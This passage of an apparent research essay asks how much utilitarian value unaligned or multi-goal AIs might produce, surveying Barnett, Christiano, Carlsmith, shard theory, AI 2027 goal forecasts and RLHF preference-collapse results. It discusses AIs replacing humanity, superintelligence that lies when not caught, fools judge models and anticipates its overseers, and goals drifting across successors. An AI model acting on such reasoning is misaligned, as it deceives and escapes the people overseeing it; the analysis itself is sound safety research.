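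Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently sophisticated minds. Many people think octopuses are conscious. Their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if these people are right, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of whatever it broadcasts to all its specialised parts.

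Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, is more wary. He thinks it is as accurate to compare our AI descendants to corporations as to children, the comparison that people tend to make when they feel they should be happy for those descendants. He considers an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit as realistic as AIs that make their own kind of art. He also distinguishes whether an AI has experiences that matter morally from whether it wants good things to happen, and thinks its preferences matter much more for the long-run future. Even if the objects an AI wanted turned out to be conscious, he would expect little valuable experience, because nobody would be optimising for it.

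Christiano nevertheless guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to build an aligned one, though he said more thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. This is not an estimate of by-product value. His main example of an unaligned AI that might deserve control is a simulated civilisation that evolved much as ours did and that its creators had tested for willingness to cooperate. He was judging by his own values, and he finds literal total utilitarianism unappealing.

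### The comparison with human control

Barnett's main conclusion is that there is no strong utilitarian reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones. He points out that few humans are total utilitarians, and that many have preferences that conflict with utilitarianism, such as the wish to leave nature as it is. He expects aligned AIs to serve mostly ordinary human consumption. Whether these AIs were conscious would then depend largely on whether conscious or non-conscious workers produced goods more efficiently, and the same would be true if the goods were for unaligned AIs.

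Barnett uses this to criticise the usual case for delaying AI. He says people argue that extinction would destroy an astronomical number of future lives, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. He replies that an asteroid would leave the universe without a civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity would probably build one of their own. Treating that outcome as the loss of nearly all future value requires a further premise, and he thinks most people rely on a preference for the human species as such, which is not utilitarian. He grants that a utilitarian could instead argue that the AIs would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering, but he had rarely seen anyone argue this in detail.

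Value fragility could be the missing premise, but it applies as much to a human civilisation without utilitarian aims as to an AI one. Barnett could be right that the two are about equally valuable, and both could still produce far less value than the same resources might have produced.

Critics answered that some humans do have utilitarian aims. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one reader expected the vast majority of utilitarian value, under humans or AIs, to come from those who deliberately create it. Suppose 10% of people, weighted by resources, want to use vast amounts of computation for good lives, while the other 90% compete for status. The 10% might buy most of the computation cheaply, because the status seekers would rather have land on Earth or the best-looking stars.

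Another commenter proposed a toy model with a million possible sets of values, all built from human moral concepts and one of them the commenter's own. Humans and an unaligned AI each hold a random selection of these sets and weight them equally, but the human selection is known to include the commenter's. If each selection contains a thousand sets, the commenter's values have a thousandth of the weight among humans. The AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding those values and would give them a thousandth of the weight if it did, so their expected weight in the AI is a millionth.

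The gap would narrow if training made AIs especially likely to acquire utilitarian values. Barnett thinks they could end up more utilitarian than humans, since they learn from human data and humans are not very utilitarian. But such an AI would have utilitarianism among its goals, so the wellbeing it created would not be a by-product.

### How large the share could be

Suppose an AI uses 10% of its resources to run conscious workers, and each unit of those resources yields a thousandth of the wellbeing that the best possible use would. The other 90% yields none. The AI then produces 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01%, of the maximum possible utilitarian value.

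In a reachable universe of 20 billion galaxies, this equals the value of two million galaxies used perfectly. Yet a partly utilitarian AI could produce as much if it gave utilitarians one ten-thousandth of its resources and they used them perfectly. In Mau's universe, workers like these in the non-utilitarian half would raise the total from 50% to 50.005%.

| Resources that run conscious minds | Wellbeing per unit, compared with the best use | Share of utilitarian value |
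|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | −0.1% | −0.01% |

A larger workforce cannot make the share substantial by itself. Even if the workers used all the resources, they would produce only 0.1% of the possible value. The assumed efficiency would have to be at least a hundred times higher for the share to reach 10%.

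The 10% figure for the workforce may be too high. An AI that has turned a galaxy into paperclips needs few workers there afterwards, except perhaps guards. The commenter who expected value to come from deliberate efforts thought that only a tiny fraction of computation would go to economic production, and that only part of this would matter morally.

The figure of a thousandth is a guess, but not an especially low one. The same commenter thought that even if two agents both maximised good experiences, one might value the other's use of computation at a hundredth of its own, or less. Minds designed to run a mine would probably produce even less value by that agent's standards.

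### AIs that look after themselves

Barnett replied that economic consumption includes much more than the labour behind it. He argued that an extremely intense positive experience matters just as much if an AI gives it to itself for selfish reasons as if another AI creates it out of altruism. He added that an aligned AI might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AIs might form a far larger population in which each has less.

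Self-interested AIs are the most plausible source of substantial utilitarian value as a by-product. If they used half of all resources for their own happiness, at a fifth of the best possible efficiency, they would produce 10% of the maximum possible value. But they would have to want happiness for its own sake, and either keep creating more AIs or become happier in proportion to the resources each of them used. The commenter doubted this, because selfish agents with no interest in creating others would be far fewer than the resources could support, and because current training methods seemed more likely to give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

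Forethought notes that most people in history sought wealth only for themselves and those close to them, and humanity still became vastly richer, because two parties can both gain by working together. It describes how self-interest might also lead to a near-best future if two views are both true. The first is that total wellbeing is all that matters. The second is that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that anyone who has such an experience becomes more likely to recognise that it is good. Selfish people would then tend to seek out the same excellent experiences.

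Forethought sees some merit in both views but thinks nobody should be confident in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very different from those of the people choosing, who would gain nothing by creating such minds. People might also prefer, perhaps reasonably, not to turn themselves into machines for producing positive experiences.

Preference utilitarians, who identify wellbeing with getting what one wants, might see more value in what the AI does. Barnett notes that on their view, it may hardly matter whether an AI is conscious, as long as its preferences are satisfied. But total utilitarianism adds up wellbeing across individuals. A single AI that fills 20 billion galaxies with paperclips satisfies one enormous preference, while the same resources could have supported an astronomical number of beings whose modest preferences were all satisfied.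 The paperclips would come close to the optimum only if a preference counted for more when it took more matter to satisfy, and it's hard to see why it should.

### Goods that many goals require

Agents with very different goals will all need knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering. If some of these are good in themselves, the future will contain some of that good whatever its rulers want. A utilitarian, however, can value them only to the extent that they contribute to someone's wellbeing. Knowledge might do so directly, because some accounts of wellbeing make it part of a good life.

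Forethought argues that goods that people want only as a means to something else are unlikely to bring the future close to its best, because people who want those goods for their own sake will usually produce more of them. It compares someone who cares about owning as many books as possible with someone who finds it useful to be well read. The first person will probably end up with far more books.

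An AI has similar reasons to stop early. It needs to discover a law of physics only once, and having a trillion more minds contemplate that law would not help it make paperclips. Forethought also warns that, on the correct moral view, something that few goals require might be much more valuable, or some of the usual means of achieving goals might be bad in themselves. It accepts that instrumental goods could make the future very good in absolute terms, as the two million galaxies in the example would, while leaving it far from the best possible.

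### Efficient workers without consciousness

Competition might eliminate consciousness from the workforce. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith compares consciousness to vacation at a very intense job, where the employer allows either none or just enough. If unconscious workers did the same work with fewer resources, an AI that didn't care about consciousness would prefer them, and an AI that insisted on conscious workers might fall behind.

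Carlsmith takes this to an extreme with "locust-like" value systems, under which all that matters is growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Anything good in a world of locusts would be a by-product. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser could agree with its rivals not to waste galaxies in a race, because it wants them for making paperclips, but a locust has no reason to accept such an agreement because it values the burning itself.

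Even locusts would need to build spaceships and keep becoming more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world would be conscious. If so, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. He finds it harder to argue that pleasure would survive too. He concludes that a world of unconstrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that people should not simply let it happen.

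Octopuses are evidence that evolution may have produced consciousness more than once, but they offer limited guidance about AI because evolution could only modify existing animals. AI designers can choose from a much wider range of minds, some of which may do the same work without experiencing anything. Even if the AI workers are conscious, it is still unclear whether their experiences are pleasant, or whether a system of a million cooperating programs contains one subject or a million.

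If the workers in the example have a 50% chance of being conscious, the expected share falls from 0.01% to 0.005%. Uncertainty about their efficiency matters much more because it could change the result by a factor of a thousand.

### When the by-product is suffering

An AI that cares about neither happiness nor suffering will use whichever workers are most efficient, and these might be miserable. Pain helps animals avoid damage and learn from mistakes. If something like pain were also an efficient way to control artificial workers, the AI would have no reason to avoid it.

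Farming shows how this can happen on a large scale. Barnett observes that humans seem to bring other conscious beings into existence most often to use them for something else, such as meat. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025, according to Forethought, it was killing more than 70 billion land animals. The people who buy the meat mostly don't want the animals to suffer, but better conditions cost money.

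If the workers in the example were as miserable as they were assumed to be happy, the share would be −0.01%. If happy and miserable workers were equally likely, the expected share would be zero. In Mau's universe, miserable workers in the non-utilitarian half would lower the total only from 50% to 49.995%. But someone who gave suffering ten thousand times as much weight as happiness would judge that the workers' suffering cancelled out all the good in the other half.

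A partly utilitarian AI could probably prevent much of this using few resources. Forethought points out that if improving the welfare of digital minds takes few resources, a minority who care about it can bargain for large improvements, even when most people are indifferent. Utilitarians who control half of the universe could offer the other side a few galaxies to use workers who don't suffer, and the other side would have little reason to refuse.

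## How training could give an AI several final goals, and whether they would last

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well. Any goals the system has come from those adjustments, because developers can't write a utility function into it directly. It might acquire several final goals because its developers aim for that, or because training on many kinds of task unintentionally produces many drives. Further training could then change this mix of goals, as could the AI's own later decisions about what to become.

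### Training an AI to be pluralist

Mau suggested that deliberately giving an AI several final goals would be fairly easy once people had learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. Mau assumed that developers would use some form of human feedback, so they could shape an AI's values by choosing who gives the feedback and how to combine the answers.

Stein-Perlman did not expect alignment with human values to look anything like asking people about their values. If Mau meant some other kind of feedback, Stein-Perlman doubted that it had any bearing on what the AI would value. He did not describe an alternative, but human feedback does leave a gap. Ratings of a chatbot's answers show which answers the rater likes, but they contain very little information about how an AI should use a galaxy, and the rater may have no opinion on that.

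Developers try to fill part of this gap with a written document. OpenAI calls this document the Spec and Anthropic calls it the Constitution, according to a note in AI 2027, a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to that scenario, describes how such a text affects an AI. The developers write down some of what they want, human or AI judges use the text to score the AI's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of what the developers want can be lost at each of these steps.

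Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec mainly govern how an AI should treat the people who use it and anyone else its actions affect. Neither is an instruction to divide resources between value systems. Kokotajlo distinguishes goals, which are about consequences, such as how much happiness there is over time, from principles, which are about other properties of an action, such as whether it misleads someone or breaks a promise. An AI that explains Catholic, Confucian and utilitarian ethics fairly, and doesn't push users towards any of them, follows a pluralist principle, but it might still have only one goal about distant galaxies, or none.

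It would be hard to train an AI to follow a document that did assign shares. Suppose the document told the AI to give each of three value systems a third of its resources. Judges could check how the AI divides a charity's budget, but no training task can include a real decision about 20 billion galaxies. An AI whose goals have diminishing returns over a few million dollars, and constant returns far above that, would pass every check and later give everything to one goal.

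Training might also change how an AI interprets the text. Kokotajlo imagines a Spec that tells an AI to act in humanity's best interests, while most of its training consists of coding and research for the company. If the AI stopped to consider whether humanity would be better off with slower progress, it would finish fewer tasks, so training would discourage the habit. The AI would learn to believe that humanity needs the company's work. The same pressure would apply to a clause about plural values, which an AI could satisfy by mentioning several moral views before doing what it would have done anyway.

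### Mixtures that nobody designed

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed, describes how an AI could form several unplanned drives. On this theory, reward strengthens whatever inside the network led to the rewarded action, in the kind of situation where the action took place, and is not itself what the trained system wants. An AI rewarded for comforting upset users may acquire a drive to comfort people, which is active mainly when somebody is upset. The same AI may acquire a drive to make software tests pass, which is active mainly when it writes code. The theory calls these context-dependent drives shards and holds that the AI's decisions result from something like bargaining among the active ones.

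A commenter under Joshc's post described people similarly, as the result of a negotiation among many possible inner agents, and thought it would be a mistake to fix the future's values at one point in that process. Kokotajlo gives an artificial example, a tiny network that learned to head for the top right of a maze and only then for the cheese, because the cheese had always been in that region during training.

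If powerful AI works like this, one decent drive among many might shape part of the future. Turner argued that getting some of an AI's motivations exactly right seems much easier than getting all of them right, and that when more motivations influence the AI's decisions, some are more likely to be good.

If an AI has ten drives with equal influence, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being utilitarian, the chance that at least one is utilitarian is about 65%, compared with 10% for an AI with a single drive. But if the drives end up with equal shares, the expected utilitarian share is a tenth in both cases. More drives make it less likely that utilitarians get nothing, but they don't raise the average. They also help only if some of them really are utilitarian, and a drive to be kind to the user in the conversation is very different from a utilitarian one.

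Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI risk, asked Turner how the shards resolve conflicts and how they eventually turn into an agent that would keep its goals after thinking them over. If one shard learns a distorted version of human values, he asked, what corrects it before the agent's goals become fixed? He also asked why it wouldn't be a catastrophe too if the agent never ended up maximising anything, given how much of the universe it might waste. And he worried that human values might get only a small share, leaving the universe with far less value than it could have had.

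Turner welcomed the questions but had no detailed proposal that answered them. He suspected they assumed that a drive is useful only if it gives the right answer about every plan an AI could search for, and he rejected that assumption. He thought realistic agents don't search for whatever plan activates a drive most strongly. He granted that the outcome might still depend on many small details of the AI's kindness, and that getting these right might be very hard.

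His reply works better for an AI that lives alongside people than for one that manages galaxies for utilitarians, because producing a large share of the possible wellbeing does require an extreme search.

Some of an AI's drives would not compete for galaxies. A participant in another forum debate about shard theory pointed out that an agent may have five goals, only one of which concerns what happens in the world. The other four might be habits or rules, like never lying or keeping code tidy, which take hardly any matter and energy to satisfy. Such an agent seems pluralist to anyone who talks to it, but it uses nearly all its resources for one goal. The same participant noted that an AI with a thousand goals is no better for humans than an AI with one if all thousand are equally alien.

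### What the AI 2027 forecasters expected

*AI Goals Forecast* lists six kinds of goal that Agent-3 might end up with. Agent-3 is a fictional AI that does the work of a human research engineer ten times faster. The forecast also describes two ways Agent-3 could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, the AI cares about several goals at once and trades them off, like a person who has a career and family but gives 10% of their income to charity. In an if-else compromise, it pursues different goals in different situations.

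Three forecasters guessed how likely each item was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The percentages add up to more than 100 because more than one item can be true.

| What the AI pursues | Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals written in its specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended, where that differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
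| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| An if-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

All three thought that some mixture was likely. This supports the claim that training could produce several goals, but the numbers are guesses, and the forecasters say they are extremely uncertain. Larsen put the chance that reward itself would be a prominent goal at 5%, while Kokotajlo put it at 50%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the team had given one particular guess about the AI's goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He added that any specific guess would be unlikely to be right.

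Kokotajlo thinks the kind of mixture that is much worse for utilitarians is twice as likely as the other. His example is a corporation that maximises profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck right outside and people were begging for help. It doesn't donate part of its profits to relief elsewhere or prepare for the next disaster, as it would if it were balancing the two goals. An AI with a utilitarian drive of this sort might rescue anyone it found suffering but never set aside even one star for creating happy lives.

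The forecast also doesn't estimate the chance that utilitarianism is part of the mixture. This matters because a weighted compromise between getting high scores and accumulating resources would also be a mixture, but it would be worth almost nothing to a utilitarian. Utilitarianism could come from the specification, the text the AI learned from, or the AI's own moral reasoning. Kokotajlo includes the last of these under "something else", along with the possibility that a true morality exists and that smart enough minds converge on it.

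### Whether further training would wash the mixture out

An AI that starts with some decent drives may lose them as developers train it to be more capable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this or something worse. In his February 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that artificial superintelligence will by default lie and steal whenever that serves its ends, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies.

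Byrnes begins by asking how an AI could run innovative companies for years or invent new fields of science. Random actions would never achieve this, so some process must find the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two candidates work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that achieve its goals. An AI that imitates people picks up their scruples along with their skills, but a search process does not, and it turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

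Today's AI systems seem to count against Byrnes's view. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, also from 2026, came about because the interviewer was surprised at how capable Anthropic's Claude Code had become while still being friendly and accepting correction. Byrnes answers that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, which also limits them. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in the same position went from the Stone Age to modern science, and Byrnes doesn't believe that language models as we know them could do the same. Any AI that could would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only a test of results would work. Over time, everything in the AI would come from that test, and the influence of human text would fade.

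One commenter was moderately optimistic and put the chance of "nice AIs" above 50%. Developers could keep training an AI's character while it learns, and the AI could check its own changes against the character it already has. In a toy calculation, each round of learning replaces 10% of whatever shapes the AI's behaviour. If developers train its character only at the start, that training's share falls to about 0.5% after 50 rounds. If character training also makes up a twentieth of each new round, its share levels off near 5%.

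Byrnes replied in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that the repeated training would stop working. A model that writes "I will be honest" tends to be honest afterwards because people who write that mostly are. If everyone who promised honesty online had then lied, the same training would produce liars. The link between what a model promises and what it does weakens as learning moves the model away from human text. Developers could instead use a fixed copy of an earlier model as the judge, but Byrnes expects a powerful learner to find ways to fool it. He expects a gentler correction to be too weak to undo the drift.

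*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether a good character chosen for a model will last. The post grants that selecting a helpful and harmless character works well now, perhaps with only a few dozen examples, and says this is apparently Anthropic's main plan for superintelligence. But it also points out that reasoning models outperform older ones because they do something other than simulate a character. Claude has kept a fairly similar character through the newer reasoning training, which is some evidence that a chosen character can last.

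Humans are the best counterexample to Byrnes's argument, since they pursue results well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most aren't sociopaths. A commenter argued that evolution produced this outcome because people are good at spotting false friends, and that developers could watch an AI far more closely than people watch one another. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent could copy any strategy that works for a kind one, and that an AI able to invent whole sciences could work out what its overseers were looking for. He agrees that there is probably a way to build a capable AI that isn't ruthless, and he is looking for it, but he doesn't think anyone has found it yet.

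An AI can be ruthless in Byrnes's sense and still have several goals. For example, an AI that ruthlessly maximised √x + √z would divide the universe equally between two linear value systems. Byrnes says he would in principle be happy with a ruthless AI that created a wonderful future for everyone, but he thinks trying to build one would be extremely dangerous, partly because the description of that future must have no loopholes. His argument counts mainly against the accidental route, because the drives most likely to fade are the humane ones that came from imitating people. If he is wrong and they persist at 5% of the total influence, their share of the universe still depends on how the AI combines its goals.

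### Reflection, self-modification and successors

If the mixture of goals survives until the AI can rewrite itself and design its successors, the AI would normally have reason to build successors that share its goals, since a successor with other goals would use the resources for something else. A utility function should therefore persist once an agent has one and can copy it accurately. But that function may or may not lead the agent to divide resources among its goals.

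An AI that values a linear sum of its goals will eventually pursue only one of them, even if it never reflects on its values. While it is weak, it may do a little for each goal because different opportunities suit different goals, but once it controls billions of similar galaxies, it will devote them all to the same goal. An AI with diminishing returns to each goal would object to that outcome, so it would refuse to start valuing its goals linearly.

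Diminishing returns also make copying errors less dangerous. If an AI with linear returns weights utilitarianism at 0.501 and its successor weights it at 0.499, the utilitarian share drops from everything to nothing, whereas with logarithmic returns it drops by 0.2 percentage points. Repeated errors in one direction would still add up. A weight of 0.5 that shrinks by a tenth each generation falls to about 0.06 after twenty generations.

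Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that an AI built with diverse goals could have successors with less diverse ones. The AI 2027 scenario includes such a change. Agent-3 acquires a badly distorted version of its specification, and its successor, Agent-4, ends up with goals that were only correlated with success in training. The scenario is fictional, but the pressure behind this change is real if a company trains each new system mostly on its performance.

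An AI with context-dependent drives has no single function to copy. Kokotajlo compares such an AI to someone who fully shares an activist group's aims while volunteering there, but never thinks at work about how their employer affects the cause. This person misses chances to help the cause that would barely hurt the company. A reflective AI might notice similar losses and look for an agreement among its drives.

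It matters a lot which drives are active when an AI designs its successor. This is an engineering task, and if only the drives that training strengthened on engineering tasks are active, they alone may determine the successor's goals. A utilitarian drive that influenced one decision in twenty could then have no share in those goals. One forum commenter suspected that recent Claude models have conflicting drives, as people do, and was most confident that the drive to write code for Anthropic would last to the end.

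If every drive takes part, they could agree to give the successor a utility function with diminishing returns. They could also agree to build two successors, each with one goal and half the resources. No pluralist AI would exist after that, but utilitarians would still have their half as long as neither successor attacked the other.

Moral reflection is harder to predict than engineering. Kokotajlo describes two friends with practically the same values who take a first philosophy class and find that they disagree strongly about trolley problems or infinite ethics. One of them might have taken the other side after watching a different film the night before. He thinks some AI systems may likewise have consistent goals only within a normal range of situations. Outside that range, they would still act very competently, but nobody could predict what they would aim for. Deciding what to do with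 the reachable universe is very far from any situation an AI would meet in training.

An AI that thinks carefully about value might also reject diminishing returns and conclude that its goals are linear. Whether this happens depends on why it has several goals. If they represent its uncertainty about what is good, further thought may lead it to settle on one, and Stein-Perlman did not expect a superintelligence to stay very uncertain. Mau had in mind an AI that values several things for their own sake. Such an AI could understand every argument for total utilitarianism and still want to divide the universe among them, just as a parent can accept that other people's children matter equally and still favour their own.

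### Slight care for humans

An AI might have some alien goal and only a very slight concern for humanity. Christiano has argued that even this could be enough to save people, because leaving them alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect an AI to spare humans for this reason.

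Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. For a person with $100 billion, the same fraction comes to about $45. Yudkowsky uses a comparison like this to argue that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so, since billionaires don't give a stranger $45 just because they would never miss it. Others reply that people do spend money on endangered species and historical relics, and that humanity as a whole is a more noticeable cause than one stranger. They add that an AI that learned from human text might feel about humans roughly as humans would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Sceptics answer that people have wiped out many species they rather liked because they wanted the habitat for something else.

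The form of the concern matters as much as its strength. Suppose the AI values its alien goal linearly with a weight of 1 and human survival at one trillionth of that. If the concern is also linear, humans get nothing. If it is satiable, with utility

U = x + 10^−12 (1 − e^(−y/k)), with k = 10^−23,

where x is the share for the alien goal and y the share for humans, the AI sets aside about 2.5 × 10^−22 of all resources. This is about half of one star's output, which is more than a billion times what Earth receives now.

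The AI might lose more by delaying its expansion than by giving up sunlight, though. One forum commenter estimated that, because the universe is expanding, each delay of a few years puts one more galaxy out of reach. One galaxy out of 20 billion is 5 × 10^−11 of the total, fifty times what human survival is worth to this AI. If taking Earth apart at once would speed up its expansion by three years, the AI would not spare the planet, because it would accept a delay of about three weeks at most. The commenter suggested that the AI might give up the least by scanning everyone and rebuilding them later. Others in the discussion worried about this sort of solution, in which humanity survives as stored files and has no say in what its survival means.

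The same commenter gave humanity about a 2% chance of controlling a significant part of the reachable universe and a 20% chance of extinction. Most of the remaining probability went to futures in which people survive, perhaps living very well, but have only a tiny share of the resources and no prospect of more. The difference between such a future and extinction is enormous to almost everyone alive.

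Under total utilitarianism, a whole star used perfectly for wellbeing would produce only 5 × 10^−22 of the maximum possible value. Even if the AI gave humans a trillionth of everything, they would have two billion stars and could produce at most 10^−12 of that maximum.

If the AI's other goals were all satiable, an equally weak but linear concern for wellbeing could still claim most of the universe.

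## What experiments show about mixed goals under optimisation

Researchers have tested whether several preferences or objectives survive when a small system optimises for them. Nobody can test how an AI would divide 20 billion galaxies, and the stakes in these experiments are only points in a simulation or the wording of an answer. But some of the results bear on how easily a mixture of goals collapses into a single one.

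### How training from feedback can erase a minority

Mau expected developers to give an AI plural values by choosing whose feedback to use. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

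*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can suppress a minority preference even if the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. In the standard reward model, the share of people who prefer A is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. To match the 60/40 split, A must score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than B. A language model that only maximises its expected score will then give A every time, and it would do the same if the raters had split 51/49.

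Developers normally add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this penalty, the best the model can do is to give each answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β)

The table applies this formula to the 60/40 case.

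| Penalty | Starting model's chances of A and B | Chances after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 100/0 |
| β = 1 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| β = 1 | 90/10 | 93/7 |
| β = 1 | 10/90 | 14/86 |
| β = 0.5 | 50/50 | 69/31 |
| β = 0.1 | 50/50 | 98/2 |

When the starting model is neutral, the results match those for diminishing returns, because the penalty strength β plays the same role as the curvature h. A low value of either exaggerates the majority's preference. When the starting model favours one answer, training also preserves much of that bias, whatever the raters prefer. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model never gives one of the answers, so the trained model never does either.

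Their remedy is a penalty that ignores the starting model. The language model maximises the average of

r − ln π

where π is the probability it gives to the answer. For two answers, this average is highest when ln(π_A/π_B) equals r_A − r_B. That difference is ln(0.6/0.4), so the model gives A 60% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty on the answer's probability achieves this match, apart from variants with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

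In practice, the new penalty encouraged nonsense. After training with it, the small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model chooses between at each step. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model may not have learned to score them properly.

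Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted the new penalty to answers that the starting model found reasonably likely. They measured how far each trained model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. The divergence fell from 1.16 under standard training to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A model would get this score if it always gave an answer that the reward model predicts only 21% of people would prefer. Some of the divergence may be an artefact, because the measure compares the probabilities of two exact texts. A model is less likely to produce a longer text word for word, so a long answer and a short one can have very different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the models expressed a minority view. Earlier work by Santurkar and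 colleagues provides more direct evidence. It found that language models often put more than 99% probability on the dominant opinion.

Even a perfect match would give the minority a chance of winning each decision rather than a guaranteed share of the resources. Suppose the model decides separately what to do with each of 20 billion galaxies, and 40% of its answers are utilitarian. Utilitarians then get very close to 40% of the galaxies. If the model instead writes one plan for all of them, utilitarians have a 40% chance of getting everything.

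The 60/40 figure is also ambiguous. Six raters in ten might firmly prefer A, or all of them might be nearly indifferent and choose A 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same difference in score either way, so developers can't use it to work out how much of the universe would satisfy the supporters of B.

### Plural answers and plural goals

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines three kinds of pluralism in AI. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of views considered acceptable in public debate.) A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population would, which is close to what Xiao and colleagues were aiming for.

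All three definitions describe a model's outputs, not what it would do with resources of its own. If a powerful AI behaved the same way when deciding how to use the galaxies, it would not reliably divide them among its value systems under any of the three definitions.

| Kind of pluralism | What the AI would do with the galaxies |
|---|---|
| Overton | Describe every reasonable plan and leave the choice to someone else |
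| Steerable | Carry out the plan of whoever directs it |
| Distributional | Choose one plan at random, with a 10% chance of the utilitarian one if a tenth of the population is utilitarian |

A model can also lose one kind of pluralism while gaining another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorts responses by whether they answer a question positively, negatively or from both sides. Before training, for example, a model might answer yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, in line with public opinion. If training leads it to explain both sides every time, it no longer matches the population, but each reader sees more of the debate. Measuring how much its answers vary would detect the loss but not this gain.

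Researchers have since begun to train directly for Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that ordinary alignment training is already compatible with it, because long chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a general language model with models of particular communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses human feedback to train one small model to present several perspectives by itself.

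This may well make a model a better adviser, but a model can explain several moral views fairly without having any goal about galaxies. If training gives such a model a final goal, that goal might be to produce balanced answers or just to score well, and neither would lead the model to set aside resources for wellbeing. Conversely, an AI with several final goals might recommend one plan with great confidence because that plan is the best compromise among them.

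*Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a smaller version of this gap in decisions that models make for organisations. It scored models on whether they reached the right output and on "process alignment", which concerns the values they applied in reaching it. In one domain, models with very different process scores had similar output accuracy, so checking only the decisions would not have revealed which values each model was using. If that can happen in ordinary office decisions, a model's answers about how to share the universe are weak evidence about what it would do if it were in control.

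### Whether models have consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function can account for a model's stated preferences across many scenarios. It reports that these preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. If models were only repeating opinions from their training text, one might expect their choices to contradict each other. The paper concludes that models develop value systems that their developers did not program.

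If coherence keeps rising, that counts against the kind of mixture Kokotajlo thought likely, in which a future AI pursues different goals in different situations. Such an AI would often fail a consistency test, since it might prefer wellbeing to knowledge in one setting and the reverse in another. Rising coherence would suggest that these goals gradually merge into one set of preferences.

The coherence of an AI's preferences is weak evidence of whether it would divide resources between different goods. If x and z are the amounts of two goods, maximising √x + √z splits the universe evenly between them and maximising 0.6x + 0.4z doesn't split it, but the two functions are equally coherent. They also agree about many everyday comparisons, such as whether more of each good is better than less.

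Questions about gambles could distinguish an agent that maximises √x + √z from one that weights two linear goals equally. The first prefers an even split to a fair coin toss for the whole universe, while the second is indifferent. *Utility Engineering* examines whether models' preferences follow expected utility, so its method could include such questions. A tester would have to repeat them at many scales, from a few lives to billions of galaxies, because a utility function can be curved at small scales and straight at large ones.

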